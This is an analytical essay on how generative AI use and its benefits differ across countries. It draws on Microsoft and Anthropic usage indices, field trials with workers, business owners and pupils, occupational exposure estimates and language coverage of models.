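Losing a foreign AI supplier would matter far more in some countries than in others, because the share of people who use AI varies widely. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in the second quarter of 2026. The highest figures were 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 per cent in Singapore, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United States, whose companies build the best models, ranked only 21st in the first quarter, with 31.3 per cent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*.

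### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

Surveys that ask the same question in every country are rare. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, instead used data that Microsoft collects from Windows computers to estimate AI use in 147 economies:

share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

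For the first term, they counted visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and left out people who used their computer for less than 90 minutes a month. For the last term, they compared each country's web traffic from phones and computers, and assumed that people divide their AI use between the two in the same proportion. They admit that this assumption is hard to check, and it matters most in poor countries, where many people have a phone but no computer.

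Windows users can refuse to share their data, and in parts of Europe most do. Where few people share data, Misra and colleagues move the country's estimated rate of AI use toward the world average. For example, if 40 per cent of the users who share data in a country use AI, the world average is 20 per cent, and people there share data half as often as average, the estimate becomes 30 per cent. This keeps small samples from producing extreme estimates, but it also makes unusual countries look closer to average than they are.

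Countries with too little data get a regional average. Burundi, Ethiopia and Uganda, for example, all have the same figure of about 6 per cent, so the series can't show which of them is ahead.

### Income, internet access and DeepSeek

Countries with higher income per person generally have a higher share of AI users. The correlation between countries' rankings on the two measures is 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. But in the 2025 estimates, Jordan had a higher share of AI users than Japan (25 per cent against 17), although Japan's income per person was more than seven times as high. Income also seems to matter less among rich countries, most of which had shares between 25 and 45 per cent. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that the gap in AI use widens sharply in countries with incomes below $20,000 per person.

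Many people in poor countries can't use a chatbot because they are offline. Misra and colleagues estimated AI use in the 111 countries with enough data for their own estimate. In the 15 with the least internet access, an average of 9 per cent of working-age people used AI, compared with 17 per cent across all 111. Among people with internet access, however, the figure in those 15 countries was 23 per cent, slightly higher than the 20 per cent in the others. In Zambia, 12 per cent of working-age people used AI, but 34 per cent of those online did.

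Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier in these countries is access, not a lack of interest. That is probably right, but connecting everyone in Zambia would not raise the national figure to 34 per cent, because people already online tend to be richer and better educated than the rest. Misra and colleagues accept that new users might have weaker digital skills. Their method may also overestimate AI use in the poorest countries, because it sets a minimum for computer ownership to keep the estimates from coming out too low.

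Estimates of AI use among internet users are implausible where Microsoft has no national figure. Burundi appears to have a higher rate (55 per cent) than France (45 per cent) because the calculation divides an average for all of East Africa by Burundi's own very small online population. The comparison of 15 countries leaves out cases like this.

A good free product can also quickly change who uses AI. After DeepSeek released R1 and a free chatbot app in January 2025, China's share of AI users rose from 8 to 20 per cent within months, while the United States' share stayed at about 25 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, so DeepSeek may have been the first easy way for many people there to use a strong model.

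The timing fits that explanation, but the size of the jump is uncertain because Microsoft has limited data from China. Forsal.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja* reports that Microsoft's estimate for China in early 2026 was only 16.4 per cent, and that official Chinese figures are much higher. The original list of 19 services did not include the Chinese services Kimi, from Moonshot, and Doubao, from ByteDance. Microsoft plans to count more services in its next edition and expects this to raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

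### How much people use it

Microsoft counts a person who tries a chatbot once the same as a person who uses one every day, as Forsal.pl points out. Anthropic's series counts conversations instead. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, took a sample of a million conversations with Claude and calculated an index for each country:

usage index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ its share of the world's working-age people

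A country with 1 per cent of the people and 3 per cent of the conversations has an index of 3. Israel had the highest index, at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.6. The United States had 3.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. A country with 1 per cent more income per person had about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person. If that relation holds across the whole range of incomes, a country ten times as rich per person uses Claude about five times as much per person.

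The gaps between countries are much larger in this index than in Microsoft's series. The share of people using AI in Singapore was about four times India's in 2025, but Claude use per person was about 17 times India's. Part of the difference may be that people in Singapore use AI more often. If so, AI would resemble earlier technologies, which reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays while the gap in how much people used them grew. Another part must come from the choice of product, since a person who uses only ChatGPT doesn't appear in Anthropic's data. France was far ahead of the United States in Microsoft's 2025 estimates but had only about half as much Claude use per person as the United States.

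Anthropic's index can't measure how much people use AI in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Some people in countries without Claude reach it through a VPN, which sends their traffic through another country, and their conversations would probably be counted as coming from that other country. This could noticeably raise the index for a small country that many VPN connections pass through.

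### Whether poor countries are catching up

Microsoft and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether the gap in AI use between countries is closing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide". OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

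Both findings can be right, because OpenAI compared growth rates while Microsoft subtracted one share from the other. Suppose the share of people who use AI rises from 10 to 14 per cent in a poor country and from 20 to 25 per cent in a rich one. Use has grown faster in the poor country, by 40 per cent compared with 25 per cent, but the gap between the two countries has widened from 10 percentage points to 11.

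If both countries kept growing at those rates, the gap would widen a little more and then start to shrink, because 40 per cent growth in the country behind would eventually add more use than 25 per cent growth in the country ahead. Faster relative growth therefore closes the gap only if it lasts. It is also easier to achieve from a low starting point. A country that goes from one user per thousand people to two has doubled its use, but has added only one user per thousand.

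Microsoft's recent figures for the "Global North" and "Global South" show how much the choice of measure matters. (The labels are loose, since the North includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.)

| Period | North, % | South, % | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

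The gap in percentage points grew each time. In the second quarter, though, use grew slightly faster in relative terms in the South, by about 5.2 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent in the North, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The ratio seems to have hardly moved since late 2025, so there is no evidence here that the South is catching up or falling further behind in relative terms.

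An undercount in China would also make the gap between the Global North and South look too large. China probably has nearly a quarter of the working-age people in the countries Microsoft classes as the Global South. If 30 per cent of China's working-age people used AI in early 2026, rather than the reported 16.4 per cent, the South's average would rise by about three points and the gap would shrink by about a quarter.

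If AI use in the South kept growing at its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, it would take almost four years to reach the North's mid-2026 level. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, so developers are copying the technology much faster than people in poorer countries are taking it up.

If you add up Claude use per person in every country, the top 20 countries had 48 per cent of the total in Anthropic's March 2026 edition, up from 45 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). By this relative measure, the gap between countries widened for Claude, even though Microsoft's ratio for AI in general barely changed. In the January edition, Anthropic found that income still explained much of the difference between countries.

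### What people in different countries use AI for

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied people who repeatedly used Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and used an AI classifier to sort 686,722 of their conversations by purpose. Schoolwork was the most common main use in two-thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer countries. People in richer countries used the chatbot more for leisure, such as hobbies and entertainment.

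This surprised them, because early studies of the internet had found that disadvantaged people used it more for distraction and less for learning. They suggest three possible explanations. Students may be the first to try AI in countries where few people use it. People in rich countries may pay for a better chatbot at work and use the free one at home. Or people in poorer countries may need more help with learning.

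The pattern persisted in 2026. Microsoft's analysis of Copilot conversations that year found that questions about homework were 32 per cent more common in the Global South than the world average, and that people there also used it more to teach themselves new skills, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. People in the North asked more often for advice and for help with shopping. If only students were using AI in the South in 2024, the difference might fade as other people join them, but use there has grown too slowly to tell yet.

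More schoolwork doesn't necessarily mean more learning. A student in Dhaka might ask the chatbot to explain a proof she couldn't follow, or she might copy the answer and learn nothing. The classifier would count both as schoolwork.

Daepp and Slaughter also found that people in Asia and Africa used English with the chatbot more than one would expect from the number who speak it, and that African languages were almost absent. English speakers may have been the first to try AI, or people may have switched to English because the chatbot worked badly in their own language. The second reason probably explains at least part of the pattern, since people seldom used the languages in which AI models scored poorly on tests.

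Models have improved since 2024, and Microsoft credits their better performance in Asian languages for part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose from about 26 per cent in the 2025 estimates to 40.6 per cent by mid-2026. But South Korea is also rich and has widespread internet access, without which the models' better Korean would have helped much less.

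### Whether people hand over whole tasks

People in the countries that use Claude least are more likely to have it do a whole task. Appel and colleagues divided conversations into automation, in which the user mainly wants Claude to complete the work, and augmentation, in which the user learns from Claude, asks for feedback or works through the task with it. The kind of work could explain some of the difference. More than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and programmers often ask for finished code.

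The difference remained after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks. Each additional point on the usage index was associated with about 3 percentage points less automation. A country with Canada's index would therefore have about 8 percentage points less automation than one with India's, if both had the same mix of tasks.

Nobody knows why, though Appel and colleagues speculate that culture or economic conditions may play a part, or that early adopters everywhere prefer to hand tasks over. The last explanation would imply that people delegate less as AI becomes common, but delegation has not fallen steadily over time. The share of conversations in which users gave Claude a complete task with little discussion rose from 27 to 39 per cent in the eight months to August 2025, while Claude was improving and gaining users. In January 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen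 again, to just over half of conversations.

Poor countries automate more, but that doesn't show they are ahead. A programmer in Bangalore who delegates a task to AI may finish sooner and take on more clients, or may be doing work that the clients will soon delegate to AI themselves.

### Differences within countries

Claude use varies widely within the United States, which a national average doesn't show. In the 2025 index for American states, which compares each state's Claude use with its share of the country's working-age people, the District of Columbia scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, while the lowest state scored 0.21. This 18-fold difference is about as large as the one between Singapore and India. The comparison is a little unfair, because the District of Columbia is a city with many office workers, and the figures for states with few conversations are uncertain.

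Income explained less than half of the variation in Claude use between American states. Jobs seem to matter too, since Claude is most useful for office work and programming. But the states have been converging. The ten states that used Claude most had 40 per cent of American use in one edition of the index and 38 per cent in the next, while use became more concentrated between countries. Better internet access and a common language may help AI spread more easily inside the United States than across borders.

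Younger and better-educated people are more likely to use AI, according to several studies that Daepp and Slaughter cite. In an early 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 23 per cent of American adults had tried ChatGPT, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 65 and over. More recently, four in five American high-school and college students were using AI for schoolwork, according to Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026).

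Women seem to have caught up with men among ChatGPT's users within about 18 months, much faster than the South is catching up with the North. In OpenAI's study of users whose first names are typically masculine or feminine, 37 per cent had feminine names in January 2024 and 52 per cent did by July 2025. Names are an imperfect guide to gender, and a worldwide average can hide countries where far fewer women than men use AI.

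### Adoption by firms

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. Exame reports that 88 per cent of organisations in one international survey used AI, up from 78 per cent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a broad sample of American businesses about their recent use of AI and gets a much lower figure. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that this figure had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

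Most American businesses are small, and the Census survey counts a hairdresser with two employees as one business, just as it does a bank. International business surveys usually reach larger organisations, which can answer yes if they use AI in a single department. The Census figure is therefore a better guide to how many firms use AI, though it understates how many people work for those firms. Neither figure measures how much of a firm's work AI does.

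Appel and colleagues found that automation made up 77 per cent of use by firms that build Claude into their own software, compared with about half of use on Claude's website. They also found signs that these firms were not very sensitive to price. For complicated work, a bigger obstacle than price may be giving the AI the information it needs, which can require a firm to reorganise its records first.

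### Chatbots and the frontier

Exame cites Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* for the widely reported figure that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the world's population in three years, nearly three times Microsoft's latest estimate. The same article ranks the United States 24th, at 28.3 per cent. If only 23 countries are above 28.3 per cent, the world average can't be 53 per cent on the same measure unless those countries contain most of the world's people. So the worldwide and national figures must count different things, and the 53 per cent should not be read as the share of people who use AI regularly.

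Microsoft's figures include one-time visitors, so they don't measure regular use either. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) acknowledges that no single measure is perfect. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all have an interest in showing that AI is spreading, and outsiders can't examine their raw records.

More importantly for a singularity, these series barely measure who uses the most capable systems. Many people with a free chatbot account get a weaker model or can ask the best one only a few questions a day. AI agents are still uncommon even in firms that use AI. In most business functions, fewer than 10 per cent of organisations use them, according to Exame.

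The country figures would also miss much of the growth in AI use if agents became common. Microsoft counts people who visit AI services, even if they ask only one question, and Anthropic's national figures cover only its chatbot. A company that ran ten thousand agents through its own software would barely appear in either series.

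## Experiments and tests of who gains from the same systems

A company that runs ten thousand agents presumably gains more from AI than a student with a free chatbot, but how much either gains can't be measured from usage records. To measure it, researchers give a system to some people, withhold it from similar people and compare the results. Most of the studies below test AI as an assistant to someone who keeps doing the work, and the two best-known used models that are now several years old.

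### Customer-support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. About 89 per cent of them worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The AI assistant in the study ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

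Workers got the tool at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people could train them to use it. This wasn't a randomised trial, since managers chose who went first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes instead:

effect = change among workers who got the tool − change over the same months among workers without it

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a busy tax season. It doesn't correct the estimate if managers picked workers who were about to improve anyway. An earlier pilot, which gave the tool to about half of roughly 50 workers, chosen at random, had similar results. However, the researchers had no records of its control group, so they had to compare the pilot workers with all the others.

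Before they got the tool, workers solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour. It added 0.30, or about 15 per cent. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30 per cent, and someone with two months' experience and the tool did as well as someone with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. (The first version, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in 2023, gave 14 and 34 per cent, and other writers still quote those figures.)

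Beginners gained most because the tool passed on what the best workers knew. Its developer had given extra weight to the best workers' chats when training it. When the software broke down, people who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. Their written English also became more fluent, which is useful to workers in the Philippines with American customers.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. Chats became faster and customer ratings rose, with the largest gains among weaker staff. But a more objective measure of quality, how often customers had to try again, did not improve overall. Among the top fifth of staff, both this measure and ratings got worse, so the gap between workers narrowed partly because the best ones did worse.

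### Business owners in Kenya

An AI adviser had almost the opposite effect on small businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan business owners. Half could ask questions of a WhatsApp assistant that used GPT-4 (March 2023). The others got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone used. The researchers then tracked revenue and profit for two months.

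An earlier version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI assistant had no clear effect on average. However, owners whose businesses had started out above the median did about 15 per cent better with the assistant, while the rest did about 8 per cent worse. The later journal version reports a loss of nearly 10 per cent for the weaker businesses and states only that the stronger owners "may have benefited". The evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses is firmer than the evidence that it helped stronger ones, because the statistical range for the stronger owners included zero.

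Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, an average of about 24 suggestions per owner, but they used different suggestions. Stronger owners chose changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a detergent that car-wash customers wanted. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising, which may not bring in customers.

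The same list of suggestions can help some people and hurt others. Suppose a quarter of the suggestions each raise profit by 4 per cent and the rest each lower it by 2 per cent. An owner who picks at random loses an average of 0.5 per cent per suggestion, while an owner who picks a good one three times out of four gains an average of 2.5 per cent. If a better model makes three-quarters of the suggestions good, the random picker also gains 2.5 per cent on average. Nobody can gain more than 4 per cent, so the gap between the owners shrinks from 3 points to at most 1.5.

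In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) suggest a general reason why the two studies differ. They distinguish prediction (working out what is likely to happen) from judgement (deciding what is worth doing). In customer support, the weaker workers were worse at predicting which reply would solve a problem, and the tool did that for them. The Kenyan owners had to judge which of many plausible ideas suited their business. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a university debating competition in which AI made the stronger debaters 12 per cent more likely to win and hardly changed the results of the weaker ones.

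They expect the difference to affect whole countries. Pay in Indian call centres and back offices might rise relative to American pay, while work that depends on judgement might concentrate in places like American technology hubs.

The explanation fits these studies well, but it may apply more to early AI than to AI in general. The Kenyan assistant could use only what owners typed into WhatsApp. A newer system might read the accounts, ask what the shop next door charges and warn an owner that a discount would lose money. In the invented example, this would be like raising the share of good suggestions, which would help the weaker owners most.

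The owners in the trial weren't typical of Kenya either. Otis and colleagues recruited them through Facebook, and the median participant was 26 and had a college degree. People with less education might find it even harder to choose between suggestions, or they might gain more because they have had good advice less often.

### Pupils in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Turkey

Education trials usually report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how far scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a pupil from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile.

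The World Bank tested six weeks of after-school AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria. Vota (2025) reports in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria* that the trial involved 800 first-year senior secondary pupils. They practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that the programme raised scores on the final test by 0.31 standard deviations overall and by 0.23 in English alone. The test also included questions about AI and digital skills.

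These are large gains for six weeks, but Vota's "proven" goes too far. The programme gave pupils extra hours of study as well as AI, so the result doesn't show how much the AI added.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that largely avoids this problem. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes, and teachers in those classes used the Gemini model in about half of their normal lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with 3.0 Pro. Teachers of the other classes had the same training but taught as usual.

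Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 SD relative to the other classes. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google has an interest in a good result, but it registered its plans in advance and hired an outside company to write and run the tests.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for every standard deviation by which a pupil's earlier score was higher:

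gain = 0.258 + 0.195 × (starting score, in SD above the average)

A pupil one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45 SD, while a pupil one standard deviation below it would gain only about 0.06 SD. The same lessons therefore widened the gap between pupils in the same classroom. Google suspects that lower motivation, computer skills and reading ability limited the weaker pupils' gains.

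How pupils use the system also matters. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group on a later exam without it. A version with safeguards for learning removed nearly all of the harm. A country that gave every pupil an ordinary chatbot could therefore make them worse at maths.

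Many pupils may not use an AI tutor at all. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading platform with elementary-school pupils. Nearly half of those who were supposed to use it on their own never did, despite having time set aside for it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. A human tutor who sat with pupils and encouraged them added one to four minutes.

The Sierra Leonean result is still encouraging for poor countries, because qualified teachers are scarce there and AI helped the teachers they had. But it doesn't show that Sierra Leone would catch up with richer countries. Pupils in Singapore can use Gemini too, and if those who start ahead gain more across countries as well as within a class, the gap would widen even as everyone learned more.

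### Which countries have the work that AI can do

Each of these trials covers one kind of work in one place. To compare whole economies, researchers estimate exposure, which is roughly the share of working time that AI could save. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated it for 141 countries. "Jagged" refers to AI's uneven abilities, since a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. The calculation is a weighted average:

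national exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of workers in the occupation × exposure of the occupation)

If half of a country's workers are clerks with an exposure of 0.5 and half are farmers with an exposure of 0.1, the national figure is 0.30. If only a tenth are clerks, it is 0.14.

| Country | Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks, % of workers | National exposure |
|---|---|---|
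| Singapore | 74 | 0.37 |
| United States | 61 | 0.32 |
| India | 14 | 0.22 |
| Mozambique | 5 | 0.16 |
| Burundi | 3 | 0.14 |

Luxembourg, with its large finance industry, has the highest exposure, slightly above Singapore's, and Burundi has the lowest. The share of white-collar workers accounts for 91 per cent of the variation between countries. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data, because more of them work in offices and sales. In the Philippines, exposure is 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. In India and Pakistan, where more women work on farms, men are more exposed.

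The International Monetary Fund had already estimated in 2024 that about 60 per cent of employment in advanced economies was exposed to AI, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries (cited in Khatri and Khanal's *The AI Pyramid*, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Murugan and colleagues, because the IMF counted each job as either exposed or not, whereas Murugan and colleagues averaged how exposed each job was. Both studies find that today's AI matters most to work that is more common in rich countries.

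The word "frontier" in the full title of *The Jagged Global Economy* is an overstatement, because nobody tested the newest AI systems on the work itself. The scores for each occupation come from the International Labour Organization, whose researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far technology could automate a sample of tasks. Experts adjusted the answers, and a model then scored the remaining tasks. Two other sets of scores produced almost the same ranking of countries, which supports the ranking but not the absolute scores. Murugan and colleagues also assume that a job involves the same work everywhere, so they treat a clerk in Delhi with paper files the same as one in Warsaw with a database. They have no figure for China, which is one of the two leading AI countries and has a large share of the world's workers.

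More exposed countries use AI more. An increase of 0.10 in exposure is associated with about 12 times as much Claude use per person and, on Microsoft's measure, a share of people using AI that is about 20 percentage points higher. But once Murugan and colleagues accounted for a country's income and its share of white-collar workers, exposure added almost nothing to their prediction of AI use. The United Arab Emirates, which has the world's highest share of people using AI, has an exposure of 0.28, below Portugal's 0.31.

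### Why exposure is different from benefit

Exposure measures how much time AI could save, but not who benefits from the saving. If customer-support workers become 15 per cent more productive, the same staff can answer 15 per cent more questions. If the number of questions stays the same, the employer needs only 87 workers for every 100 it had before. The employer might also raise wages, cut prices or keep the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, so their study can't show how much of the gain went to the Filipino workers.

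Some exposed work is also in places where few people can use AI. Almost 70 per cent of Burundi's exposure comes from people who farm, fish, hunt or gather to feed themselves. An AI adviser on crop diseases might well save a farmer there some time, but she would need a phone to use it. The figure also leaves out benefits unrelated to a person's job, such as cheaper medicines.

A country can be exposed to AI through work that its people do abroad. In 2024, migrants from Tajikistan, mostly in Russia, sent home money worth 48 per cent of the country's economic output. Tajikistan is in the least exposed quarter of countries when only its domestic economy is counted, but it rises to around the boundary of the most exposed quarter when Murugan and colleagues include these remittances. They probably overstate the risk, because they use the average exposure of all Russian jobs, and many Tajik migrants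 do construction and other manual jobs that today's AI can't do. A similar result would be more worrying for a country whose migrants work in offices.

### Languages

A system's usefulness also depends on the language a person speaks. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, looked at 6,003 languages and counted the models and datasets for each on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish them. They used copies of the site from every December between 2020 and 2025. When they ranked languages by their number of models, the numbers fell steeply:

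number of models ∝ 1 ÷ rank^α

Among the top 116 languages, the number of models falls with a language's rank as a power law with an exponent (α) of about 0.89, so the 40th language has a little over half as many models as the 20th. Further down, α is 1.69, and the 400th language has less than a third as many as the 200th. Nearly all of the top 116 are official languages of a state or an international body. English has far more models than even this pattern implies. It gained as many as 50,000 in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four.

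The number of speakers explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in how many models a language has. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers.

Occhini and colleagues say that inequality between languages is growing exponentially, but they note that they measure developers' effort, not the quality of the models. The closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude don't appear on Hugging Face, and a single one can serve people in many languages. English speakers already have plenty of models, so another thousand would do little for them. The growing gap in the number of models therefore doesn't show that the service people get is becoming more unequal.

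Occhini and colleagues also estimated how many people speak a language with at least one ready-to-use conversational model. That number grew much earlier and faster than mobile phone or personal computer use did, then slowed. The measure is generous because one poor model is enough to count a language as covered, and a developer can list hundreds of languages for a model that handles most of them badly.

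Models have become better at Korean and some other Asian languages, but Korean is spoken in a rich country and has a great deal of written text. For most smaller languages, it is hard to tell whether quality is catching up, because tests, like models, are concentrated on larger languages. Without a good test in Kuanyama, for example, a developer can't easily find out that its model handles the language badly.

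The trials also provide little evidence about these languages. The Nigerian pupils were learning English, schools in Sierra Leone teach in English, and the Filipino workers were answering Americans. People who don't know a widely spoken language might gain much less from the same systems.

### Systems that replace the worker

In every trial above, a person still did the job, studied or made the choice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms may later build AI that replaces workers like those in their study. Beginners would then lose their advantage from AI, because neither they nor the experts would have the job.

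The change could look like a success for workers until late in the process. If AI takes over a share s of the work on each customer's problem, a worker can handle 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many.

| Share of the work that AI does | Problems per worker, compared with no AI | Workers needed for the same number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 | 87 of every 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
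| 100% | – | 0 |

The first row roughly matches the customer-support study. Productivity per worker is highest just before the job disappears, so a trial at the 90 per cent stage would show a tenfold gain. Demand for support would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed at that point. Agrawal and colleagues hope that call-centre pay will rise in India relative to the United States, but that depends on AI staying near the top of the table. At the bottom, the savings would go to the American software company, its customers and its AI supplier, and the best Filipino workers' chats would have helped to train the AI that replaced them.

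Office workers in rich countries would probably be the first to lose their jobs to AI, since they do most of the work it can already do and are the most expensive to employ. According to Murugan and colleagues, white-collar staff earn 74 per cent of wages in the United States and 30 per cent in India. AI that replaced only those jobs would therefore take a much bigger share of wages from Americans than from Indians, though Americans also own most of the leading AI companies.

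The Kenyan result could change in either direction. A far more capable system might run the business itself, so the owner's judgement would matter less. But only about 320 owners in the trial had the assistant, too few to show what would happen if every car wash in Nairobi had an equally good one. Competition would then remove much of the advantage, and drivers would get cheaper washes.

The education results might hold up better, because nobody can do a pupil's learning for them. A more capable tutor could explain fractions better, and might do so in Kuanyama if it could learn the language from a little text or from conversations with speakers. Pupils would still have to use the program. If machines did most work, learning more mathematics might no longer lead to a better-paid job.

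Exposure figures differ between countries now mainly because AI is good at office work and can't dig a field. If AI and robots could do every job, exposure would be 1 in both Luxembourg and Burundi, and the figures would be useless for comparing countries. The two countries would still differ in how many of the machines their people owned.
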